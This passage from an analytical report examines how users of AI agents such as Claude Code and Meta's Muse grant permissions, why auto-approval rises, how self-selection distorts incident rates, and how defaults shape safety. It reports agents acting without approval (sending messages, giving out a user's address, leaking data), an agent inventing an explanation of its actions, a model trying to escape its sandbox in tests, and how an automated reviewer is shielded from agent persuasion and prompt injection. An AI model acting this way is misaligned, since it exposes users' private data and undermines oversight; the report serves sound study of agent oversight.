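Experienced users may also give the agent different work. Anthropic had its model Claude classify individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A human appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Approving each step individually is practical when a task has three steps, but hardly so when it has three hundred. If users bring longer jobs as they gain experience, they may auto-approve more without trusting the agent more.

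A study of newcomers shows how much the task can matter. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for 25 to 30 minutes. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. The agent worked with invented documents and a test email account. After each of five tasks, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

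| Task | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students said the riskiest part of the email task was that the agent sent the message without a confirmation step. One admitted telling it to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". The user accepts that the agent did the job competently but wishes it had asked first.

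The students also rated the email task as the least successful, at 3.70, so some of their distrust may have been about quality. The study also can't show which feature of the email worried them, since it couldn't be unsent and someone else would see it. High stakes alone don't seem to have been enough to make them distrust the agent. The assignment check had the highest stakes, but the agent only reported on the files and left the student to submit them.

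The same person wanted approval prompts for one task and could do without them for another on the same afternoon. Someone who first uses an agent to send emails and later uses it mostly to search files could therefore switch to full auto-approve without becoming any bolder. The sessions were too short to show whether, after a month, the students would still have wanted a prompt before each email.

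### Getting used to the prompt

Habituation means responding less and less to something that keeps happening without consequence, like the hum of a fridge. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson and colleagues showed people security warnings while scanning their brains. Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning.

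Anthony Vance and colleagues then followed people for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). Over a five-day working week, participants paid less and less attention to repeated warnings, though their attention partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing phone apps became less likely to heed permission warnings. In both experiments, the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

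But people don't ignore every warning. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined millions of browser warnings for *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Users clicked through about 10% of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, but about 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, which are often false alarms.

Approval prompts are more like the certificate warnings, because they all look alike, appear constantly and usually concern something harmless. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which is consistent with habituation.

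Annoyance explains why people turn prompts off better than habituation does, since a habituated user hardly notices the prompts and has little reason to turn them off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people face so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had let every action run without a prompt. According to the paper, these users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. People can therefore choose full auto-approve without trusting the agent any more than they did on the first day.

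For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn companies not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of what a user wants. A person who clicks "allow" forty times may trust the agent, or may only be trying to finish quickly.

### How the share could rise without anyone changing

Suppose 1,000 people start using an agent, and 200 of them always use full auto-approve while 800 always approve by hand. Nobody switches, but many find the agent isn't worth the trouble and leave. If 60% of the auto-approvers stay and 20% of the others do, 120 auto-approvers and 160 others remain. The share using full auto-approve has risen from 20% to 43%.

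For a given starting mix, auto-approvers' share of the remaining users depends only on the ratio between the two groups' staying rates. At the start there is one auto-approver for every four other users. If auto-approvers are three times as likely to stay, there will be three for every four other users who remain. A ratio of about 2.7 raises their share from 20% to 40%, and a ratio of 1.5 raises it to 27%.

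Cautious users might well leave sooner, since an agent that stops every few seconds saves them less time. But a threefold difference is large. At Microsoft, having many colleagues who used the agent raised engineers' odds of continuing by only 66%. Serious accidents also give bold users a reason to leave that cautious users mostly avoid. If enough bold users left after accidents, their share would fall.

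But people can be missing from the later sessions without having quit. A careful developer who opened Claude Code once a day from September would have reached about 150 sessions by the time Anthropic published its figures. Full auto-approve may also help people accumulate sessions, since someone who isn't answering prompts can run several agents at once. The two groups could therefore differ much more in how many people reach 750 sessions than in how many keep using the product.

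The students in the OpenClaw study would probably have sorted themselves this way. Nine said they would use such an agent only for low-risk personal tasks, while seven said they would use it for many everyday tasks. A company that looked only at heavy users a year later would mostly see people like the seven.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledges this problem in a report on learning curves among users of Claude.ai, its chat product. The report compares people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude, and the gap was about three points when both groups were doing the same kind of task. Anthropic suggests that people may learn by doing, but notes that its data leave out those who signed up a year ago and have since left.

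Those long-standing users were also less likely to hand over a whole task with one instruction, and more likely to work through it with Claude in several steps. More experienced users don't always give an AI system more freedom, though chatting carries much less risk than letting an agent act.

### Watching more, or no longer looking

The rise in auto-approval, whatever its cause, matters less if experienced users supervise well in another way, as Anthropic argues they do. In its view, newcomers approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

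The reasons users interrupt agents partly support this. Claude analysed 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Users usually have to follow the work to do that. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a person can notice a stuck agent without reading anything.

However, a user who approves actions by hand can also redirect the agent by refusing a prompt. Without prompts, interrupting is the main way to stop it partway through. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% may therefore replace refusals rather than add supervision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* draws a more modest conclusion from the same figures, that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

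The figures also don't show that the people who auto-approve are the people who interrupt. Suppose auto-approvers account for 40% of experienced users' turns and never interrupt. If everyone else interrupts in 15% of their turns, the average is still 9%.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this fall as good news and the rise among its customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, since the staff figures count interventions per session and the customer figures count interrupted turns. But if either a rise or a fall can be a good sign, the number of interruptions is a poor measure of how well people supervise.

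Interviews give a better idea of what experienced users do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. They sought out heavy users and early adopters, and 12 of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked for its reasoning. When they noticed a problem, it was often because a run was taking unusually long. One had found that correcting an agent halfway through didn't work, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

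They put their effort in before and after the run rather than during it. Beforehand, they wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed a plan with it and split large jobs into small ones. Afterwards, they reviewed the code, some very strictly. One read and approved every line of any software that had to fit into a larger system. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration.

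Many also took shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, that code was correct if it passed its tests, and that a quick look would reveal any problem. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, because the lines "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues consider such shortcuts necessary, because nobody can follow everything an agent does.

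Most of these shortcuts help find bad code, but they are much less useful for finding bad actions, because a program can pass every test even if the agent has read a password file or sent data to a stranger. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them. People who leave an agent running for hours might behave differently.

Experienced users may not notice more even when they check the agent's work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied checks didn't catch. Participants found and fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases. When they missed it, they rated their confidence in their solution 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

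Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, so programming skill seemed to help. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, though a group of 36 is too small to rule out a modest one.

Participants improved during the study, fixing 28% of the hidden mistakes in the first half and 51% in the second. Between the halves, they saw how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may account for some of the improvement, but this feedback probably helped too. People who use agents at home or at work seldom learn which of their approvals were unwise.

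Experienced users probably notice when an agent's work is going badly, since they want the work done. There is much less reason to think they notice when the agent does something harmful while the work is going well.

### Following the same people

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of the drop-out problem by comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. The study covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by AI agents to public GitHub projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half.

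Approval of changes written by humans in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on the agents' code in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of habituation. But reviewers also have less to write when they find fewer problems, and the agents received updates during the year. The study didn't measure the code's quality, so it can't show whether reviewers got used to the agents or the agents got better.

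About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% stayed the same. Experience seems to matter, but its effect depends on the person. Reviewing code also differs from granting permissions, because a reviewer sees finished work and can still reject it.

To distinguish between the four explanations, a similar study of permissions would need to record each user's setting in every session, the kind of task, the time taken to answer each prompt, and the date of the last session.

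| Explanation | What the same users' records should show |
|---|---|
| Earned trust | They grant more after good runs and less after bad ones |
| Habituation | They answer prompts faster and refuse fewer dangerous ones, then recover somewhat after a break |
| Change in tasks | They use the same setting for the same kind of task throughout |
| Drop-out | Their settings barely change, but those who approve by hand leave or use the agent less |

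More than one of these explanations could be true. An experiment would help separate them, for example by showing some randomly chosen users far fewer prompts for harmless commands. If those users stayed longer and switched prompts off less often than other users, annoyance would be a more likely cause than trust.

Anthropic can already link a person's Claude Code sessions, so without running an experiment it could look at the first 50 sessions of only those users who reached 750. If they were already using full auto-approve in 40% of those early sessions, they hardly changed, and the rise comes from which users stayed. If they started at 20%, they did change.

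It would also have to compare them with people who joined later, because permissions were loosening across the whole product. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, the share of command-line users with a handwritten allow-rule for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Someone reaching their 750th session might therefore grant more permissions partly because users in general were granting more by then. The records would need to come from before 14 August 2026, when Anthropic began making automated review the default and newcomers no longer had to choose between answering permission prompts and turning them off.

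## How does self-selection distort incident rates?

An agent can appear to become safer or more dangerous just because different people start using it. Companies and researchers usually measure safety with an incident rate, which is the number of harmful events divided by a measure of use, such as users, sessions or actions. But people choose whether to use an agent and which settings to turn on. This self-selection means that an agent's incident rate in its first year may be a poor predictor of the rate in its third. It can also make a setting look protective when the people who choose it would have had few incidents anyway.

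### The numbers behind a rate

Suppose a company divides its agent's users into groups. For each group, it needs to know the group's share of all users, how many risky actions each member's agent takes in a week, and the chance that one of those actions causes harm. Multiplying these numbers for each group and adding up the results gives the weekly incidents per user:

incidents per user = sum over all groups of (share of users × risky actions per user × chance of harm per action)

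Dividing this by the average number of risky actions per user gives the incidents per action.

A risky action is one that could do damage, such as deleting a file or sending a message. The permissions people grant affect how many of these actions an agent takes and how likely each one is to cause harm. An agent without access to an inbox can't send a bad email from it, and an agent in a sandbox can delete files without touching the user's only copies.

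If an early user's agent takes 100 risky actions a week and causes harm in 1 of every 10,000, and a later user's agent takes only 20 but causes harm in 5 of every 10,000, both users can expect 0.01 incidents a week, or about one every two years. The later user's rate of harm per action might be higher because later users keep fewer backups and give vaguer instructions.

At first, 90% of the agent's users are early users. Two years later, they make up only 20%.

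| Each week, per 1,000 users | 90% early users | 20% early users |
|---|---|---|
| Risky actions | 92,000 | 36,000 |
| Incidents | 10 | 10 |
| Incidents per 10,000 risky actions | 1.1 | 2.8 |

The number of incidents per user hasn't changed, but each action now appears more than two and a half times as dangerous. Neither the product nor either group's behavior has changed, so it would be wrong to blame the latest software update. The average action really is riskier than before, because people whose agents make more mistakes now account for a larger share of the actions.

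A change in users can also hide an improvement in safety. If engineers had halved the chance of harm for both groups in those two years, the overall rate would still have risen from 1.1 to 1.4 incidents per 10,000 actions.

Counting incidents per user avoids the problem in this example only because both groups happen to have the same expected number of incidents per user. If later users' agents took 40 risky actions a week instead of 20, each later user would average 0.02 incidents a week. The overall rate per user would rise from 0.011 to 0.018 as more of them joined. To know whether the product has changed, the company has to calculate a separate rate for each group.

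Rates can also fall because people leave after an incident. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 users each have a 5% chance of an incident each week, while the other 900 each have a 0.5% chance. The initial rate is 9.5 incidents a week per 1,000 users. If everyone who has an incident quits and nobody new joins, about 36 of the higher-risk users and 814 of the others remain after 20 weeks. The rate has fallen to 6.9 per 1,000, although the agent is no safer for any of them. Something similar could happen when people such as Robb and Stanton disconnect their accounts after a bad experience.

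### Lessons from insurance

Economists have studied a similar problem in insurance, where people also choose whether to have protection. Adverse selection occurs when people who know they are at high risk are more likely to buy cover. The insured then have more claims than average, even if the insurance itself causes none of them.

Advantageous selection is the opposite pattern, in which cautious people may be both more likely to buy insurance and more likely to avoid accidents. De Meza and Webb (2001), in *Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets*, built a theoretical model in which people who tolerate risk take few precautions and are reluctant to insure. They can still be attracted by low premiums, which are low because safer, more cautious people have already bought cover. In the model, a tax on insurance drives the reckless customers away first.

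Both kinds of selection can occur in the same market. In *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information* (2006), Finkelstein and McGarry studied long-term care insurance in the United States. In 1995, the 5,072 people in their main sample, whose average age was 78, estimated their chances of moving to a nursing home within five years. As adverse selection predicts, those who gave higher estimates were more likely to move to one and more likely to have insurance, even after Finkelstein and McGarry allowed for the risk that insurers would have calculated.

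Yet insured people were no more likely than others to enter a nursing home. Cautious people seem to have cancelled out the effect. Those who said they always wore a seat belt were 5.3 percentage points more likely to have the insurance and 5.9 points less likely to enter a nursing home. A seat belt does little to prevent the frailty that leads most people to nursing homes, so wearing one was probably a sign of general caution. However, once the comparison allows for everything insurers ask about on their application forms, the difference in nursing home entry shrinks to 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

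But careful people don't always have fewer accidents. Finkelstein and McGarry cite research on car insurance in which the most risk-averse people tended to be the riskier customers.

An agent's protective settings could attract either careful or careless users. Suppose careful users have 1 incident per 10,000 actions, careless users have 3, and a new sandbox has no effect. If careful users account for 80% of the actions inside the sandbox and 30% of those outside it, the incident rate per 10,000 actions is 1.4 inside and 2.4 outside. The sandbox therefore appears to prevent about 40% of incidents.

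Suppose the sandbox halves the chance of harm, but people mostly use it for dangerous jobs. If these jobs would otherwise cause 6 incidents per 10,000 actions, they cause 3 per 10,000 in the sandbox, while ordinary jobs outside it cause 2 per 10,000. A company that compared the last two rates might wrongly conclude that the sandbox made the agent more dangerous.

The effort a setting requires also affects who uses it. *Advantageous selection without moral hazard* (De Donder, Leroux and Salanié, 2022) explains that when selection is advantageous, a price rise drives out the costliest customers first. An evening of configuration may have the same effect as a high price, leaving mostly careful people in the sandbox. If the company later makes the sandbox easy to turn on, less careful people will join them and the incident rate among sandbox users may rise, even though the sandbox protects each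 person as well as before.

People with insurance may also take less care because an accident will cost them less, an effect economists call moral hazard. Someone might similarly be less careful with an agent in a sandbox. A high incident rate among protected users can therefore reflect who chose the protection, how they behaved once they had it, or both.

### Flagged sessions in Claude Code

These problems matter for one of the few published comparisons of harm under different agent settings. In its article announcing automated review as Claude Code's default, Anthropic compared sessions from May and June 2026 in which users approved actions manually with sessions under automated review. It included only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis.

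A model graded each flagged session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had requested the action. For severity, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database (one that a live service depends on) scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action that scored at least 7 for severity and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Anthropic found a lower rate under automated review at every severity level it tested, and concluded that automated review leads to fewer harmful actions.

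That conclusion depends partly on how often Anthropic flagged sessions in each mode, which it doesn't report. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode and serious harm occurred only in flagged ones.

| Share of sessions flagged | Harmful sessions, manual approval | Harmful sessions, automated review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% in both modes | 63 | 24 |
| 1% manual, 2.6% automated | 63 | 62 |
| 1% manual, 3% automated | 63 | 72 |
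| 2% manual, 1% automated | 126 | 24 |

If Anthropic's systems flagged automated-review sessions more than about 2.6 times (6.3 / 2.4) as often as manual ones, automated review would have the higher rate of serious harm across all sessions. If they flagged manual sessions more often, the advantage of automated review would be larger than the published figures suggest.

The flagging rates may differ for two reasons. Anthropic says automated review lets the agent work for longer stretches, and a longer session gives the safety systems more actions to flag. Blocked actions may also trigger flags. At the software company Gusto, the reviewing model had blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. If blocked actions do trigger flags, automated review would have prevented the harm in many of the flagged sessions.

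Looking only at flagged sessions might be fair if a flag means that the agent attempted something dangerous, and if the systems spot attempts equally well in both modes. The percentages would then show how often each kind of review let a dangerous action through. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag, so readers can't tell whether this is what it measured.

The people in each group also differed, because automated review wasn't yet the default and users generally had to choose it. They may have chosen it for safer work. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and users who followed similar advice would have used manual approval for the jobs in which one mistake can score 7. Manual approval would then have a worse record because the work was riskier, even if it was just as good at preventing mistakes.

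Other differences might have made manual approval look safer. Some people who chose automated review would otherwise have switched off every check, and they may have been careless in other ways too. Without data on the users and their tasks, it is hard to say which selection effect was stronger.

Under "manual approval", a person may not have seen the harmful action. A broad allow-rule, such as one for Python, may have let the action run without a prompt, since Claude Code ignores such rules only under automated review. If Anthropic's manual group included sessions with these rules, part of the gap comes from comparing automated review with no review. The gap would still favour automated review, since many people write such rules, but it would be weaker evidence of how well people judge the prompts they see.

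The definition of unrequested harm also matters. Someone who clicks "allow" when the agent proposes deleting a table has agreed to the deletion but hasn't asked for it. Counting the deletion as unrequested is reasonable, because permission prompts exist to catch such mistakes, but the 6.3% figure would probably be lower if the grading model counted approval as a request.

The study included only people who shared their data, which makes the result harder to apply to everyone else. People who refuse to share their data may also be more careful about what they approve, in which case manual approval could work better for them. The restriction doesn't explain the gap between the modes by itself, since it applied to both.

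### Checks that would help

The simplest check is for Anthropic to publish how many sessions ran in each mode and how many it flagged. Anyone could then see whether the ratio of the two flagging rates was near 2.6. The counts would also show how much of the difference might be due to chance. A gap between 6.3% and 2.4% would be borderline evidence of a real difference with 200 flagged sessions in each mode, and strong evidence with 1,000 in each.

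Anthropic could also grade a random sample of sessions that its systems didn't flag, to check whether the systems miss more harm in one mode than in the other. The sample would have to be large. If 1% of manual sessions are flagged and 6.3% of those contain serious harm, flagging finds about 6 harmful sessions in every 10,000. Grading 1,000 unflagged sessions and finding no harm would rule out only rates above about 30 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 6 in 10,000 would take about 5,000 sessions without any harm.

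Anthropic could reduce the distortion from users choosing their own mode by comparing sessions of similar length and with similar tasks, especially those that involve production systems. It could also compare the same person's sessions in both modes, which would remove stable differences between careful and careless users. Some differences would remain, because the same person may switch to manual approval whenever a job looks dangerous.

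The transcripts given to the grading model shouldn't show which mode a session used, so Anthropic would first have to remove the approval prompts and refusals, which reveal it. People should also check some of the model's grades.

The published gap still has some value. Anthropic's controlled test with 1,053 paid testers, which applied both kinds of review to the same commands, also favoured automated review. Automated review may well be safer for most users, but the figures from flagged sessions don't show that switching to it will cut a given user's risk by 60%.

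### Who notices an incident and tells others

The public mostly learns of an incident when someone notices it and talks about it, and the people who do this aren't typical users. Anthropic can at least examine sessions that nobody complained about.

Robb learned of his keyboard sale from a message Muse sent him late that night. By then, the buyer had waited from about 9:15 to 9:38pm, left, and given him a negative rating, according to *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026). If Robb had been downstairs with the keyboard, the sale might have gone through and he might have had nothing to report, though Muse would still have given out his address without asking.

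Robb was also unusually well placed to publicise what happened, because he makes videos about consumer technology. He told Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, that he had gone into the experiment "like a guinea pig". His posts spread widely and Meta contacted him. Someone with few followers could have had the same experience without any journalist hearing of it.

In a similar but smaller incident during Bhatia's month with Instinct, the agent sent a reply to a company's press representative without his approval while he was still working on it. No harm came of it, and most people would probably have grumbled and moved on. The incident became public because Bhatia was writing an article about the agent.

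People can also disagree about whether an incident happened at all. David Singleton, who works on Muse, said his team had investigated similar reports with users and consistently found that "Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) found it unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authority it already had.

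The incident rate depends on what counts as an incident. Robb's case clearly counts if an incident is an agent doing something its user didn't want, but it may not count if an incident requires the agent to break its permissions, because he chose "always allow." A company that uses the narrower definition will report fewer incidents, especially among people who grant broad permissions, because their agents have fewer restrictions to break.

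Aten's claim that Muse read his private messages is even harder to classify. The software developer Manton Reece tried to reproduce it by adding test code to his own Mac app. Reece (2026) reports in *Muse privacy and trust* that macOS blocked the app from reading the message database because he hadn't granted it full disk access. When he tried to reach the database through another program, the system displayed a prompt he thinks Aten would have noticed. Reece is fairly confident that Muse doesn't read messages without permission, but his test can't show what happened on Aten's computer. He also believes Muse invented its first explanation of how it had seen the messages, so the agent's own account is poor evidence.

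### Incidents that users would never have reported

Some of the most serious reports about Muse came from Meta's own employees. In internal posts reviewed by Reuters, they wrote that the agent had looked into encrypted messages, made up information about purchases and sent people chats that seemed to be meant for someone else (Paul, 2026, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*). One employee received a reminder on her personal phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, according to *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026).

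Meta described the cases as isolated incidents (Constantin, 2026, *An extreme privacy violation*). Employees are well placed to notice problems because they know how the product should behave and have colleagues to tell. But they may also run into problems that customers don't. Meta said its staff have access to different versions of Muse from the public, according to *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the posts. Incidents reported by employees therefore can't simply be added to a rate for ordinary users.

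In the same report, an employee describes a message about the weather and tides that also contained two bank balances, $2,722.58 and $5,899.57. The employees said such balances weren't theirs. This was a serious leak if the figures belonged to another user, but a strange and much less harmful mistake if Muse made them up. The recipient couldn't tell which, and if the balances were real, their owner had no way to know about the leak.

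In another case, outside researchers found that they could open 6,800 conversations people had shared from Muse, some of which included internal company documents. Meta then suspended the sharing feature (Washenko (2026), in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*). Someone counting incidents could record this as one design flaw, as 6,800 exposed conversations, or as only the conversations that contained something private. These choices give very different rates, and probably few of the people affected would have noticed anything themselves.

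These cases suggest that public reports overrepresent visible mistakes, such as an early email or a stranger at the door, and underrepresent quiet leaks. The reports may also misrepresent how the incident rate is changing. In the example of early and later users, suppose early users publicise one in five of their incidents, because more of them are journalists or have large audiences, while later users publicise one in fifty. The public then hears of about 1.8 incidents a week per 1,000 users when 90% are early users, but about 0.6 when 20% are.

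Publicised incidents fall from 0.20 to 0.16 per 10,000 actions, while the true rate rises from 1.1 to 2.8. Anyone who relied on public reports would think the agent was becoming safer. News coverage could have the same effect, since journalists are less likely to write about the thousandth unapproved email than the first. But publicity can increase reporting for a while, because people who have read about one case may recognise something similar on their own phone.

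### What a public catalogue can count

The AI Incident Database, which includes Stanton's and Vo's accounts of Instinct, helps researchers find out what kinds of things go wrong. They can use it to compare similar failures in different products, show that a particular failure has happened at least once, and avoid counting the same event many times. For example, several news outlets reported Robb's one failed sale, and Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* retold it alongside Aten's disputed case.

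A catalogue of reported problems leaves out those that nobody noticed or reported. It also doesn't count the times an agent worked as intended, so a researcher would need a separate measure of use to calculate a rate. Muse had more than 10 million downloads by mid-November 2026, but dividing the few public cases by that figure would give a tiny rate that mostly reflected how rarely people publicise incidents. Downloads also include people who opened the app once and never connected an account.

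AI companies know of far more incidents than the public does. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September 2026, many of which had not become public. The total covers real-world use and internal testing, and includes both successful and failed attempts to get around safeguards. Most of the incidents weren't known to have caused harm outside the companies.

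That total isn't a rate either. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so if 4% of 500,000 runs went wrong, there would be 20,000 incidents. Many of the tests are also designed to provoke bad behaviour. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, but it couldn't complete the task without escaping. Customers rarely give an agent such a task, so the 1.5% figure doesn't measure how often it would try to escape while doing their work.

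## Which defaults suit people who did not choose to be first?

Many of the first people to use AI agents changed the settings. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written their own allow-rules for shell commands. People who start later may never open the settings, and some won't have chosen the agent at all. Anthropic reports that the company Garner Health, for example, made automated review the default for all 550 of its employees. For these people, what the agent may do depends largely on the default.

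No published study appears to compare how often early and late users of agents change their settings. The expectation that later users will change them less comes mainly from research on other kinds of default. It also fits Anthropic's published finding that, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default, newcomers used full auto-approve about half as often as the most experienced users.

### Why people keep the default

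One of the best-known studies of defaults, Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), examined a large American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k), a workplace retirement savings plan. Fifteen months after the change, participation was 48 percentage points higher among new employees and 11 points higher across the whole company, according to Choi, Laibson and colleagues.

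Many of the new employees also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. The default got more people to save but left many of them with a plan they probably wouldn't have chosen. An agent's default could similarly give cautious people a more permissive agent than they want, or busy people one that interrupts them constantly.

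*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default shifted choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For an option that half of people would otherwise pick, a shift of that size raises the share to roughly three-quarters. The results varied widely, though, and some studies found no effect or the opposite one.

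People keep defaults partly because changing them takes effort. A Claude Code user can change the permission mode in a second by pressing Shift+Tab, but only if they know that the modes exist. People may also take a default as advice. Madrian and Shea thought some employees had seen their company's default fund that way, and an agent's user may likewise assume that its maker has picked the safest setting.

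Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain, makes people favour what they already have. People who start with approval prompts feel they are giving up protection if they turn them off, and people who start without them feel they are giving up speed if they turn them on.

*The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had more influence on people who had to decide quickly. When people had longer to decide, the default made little or no difference. Someone who installs an agent to finish a job that afternoon is therefore especially likely to keep its default permissions.

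### How Claude Code stopped asking

Until 2026, Claude Code users had to approve every file edit and shell command unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this default as "purposefully conservative", but adds that it prevented people from starting a large task and walking away. Users who wanted to do that could use bypass mode, which Anthropic considered unsafe outside an isolated environment.

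Anthropic introduced automated review on 24 March 2026, as SiliconANGLE reported that day in *Anthropic unchains Claude Code with auto mode* (2026). It was a middle option that Team plan customers could turn on, but Anthropic still recommended running it in an isolated environment.

The second model reviews only some of the agent's actions. Anthropic said at the launch that the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, since a developer can usually undo such edits. Most other actions go through a fast check that errs towards blocking. If the check flags an action, the model reviews it again and reasons about it before deciding.

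The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain a prompt injection. When the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

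In Anthropic's tests at the time, this process blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried something dangerous that the employee hadn't authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Asking an agent to tidy up a proposed code change, for instance, doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that for someone who approves every action carefully, automated review was "arguably a regression".

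Less than five months later, on 14 August 2026, automated review became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, although users who had already set a different default could keep it. Enterprise customers still had to turn it on, which gave their administrators time to consider the change. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, it was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

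The developer Jeroen Vonk had already moved all his work to automated review in June, knowing what it did and accepting the blame if it went wrong. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) points out that a default is different because it also applies to everyone who never thought about it.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Many users of these apps don't write code. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes one of the apps as bringing Claude Code's abilities to other kinds of office work. But the data Anthropic had published to support the August change came only from Claude Code. A reviewing model that is good enough for programmers, who can usually restore an earlier version of a file, may not be good enough for a sales team, which can't unsend an email.

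### The 1,053 testers

The main evidence for the August change was Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who refused a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to automated review, which blocked 89% of them.

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

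The tester caught six cases that automated review missed. If Claude Code had used both checks and let either one block a command, it would have stopped 89.6% of cases instead of 89.0%. Adding a typical tester's approval to automated review would have meant many more interruptions for almost no extra protection.

The setting was artificial, however. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made some of them careless. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made others more careful than usual. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where the danger depends on what the user wanted.

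Testers refused the planted command about 17% of the time early on, but only 5% after many prompts, while automated review did equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline is a difference between people, and those who reached fifty prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Since most testers missed the command even early on, fatigue can't be the main reason they missed it.

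Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that automated review was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison (2026) noted that it had missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

Those claims rest on a test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with automated review. But Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks in bypass mode. That left automated review with almost nothing to prevent, so the test does not strongly support the new default.

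### Limits the user never mentioned

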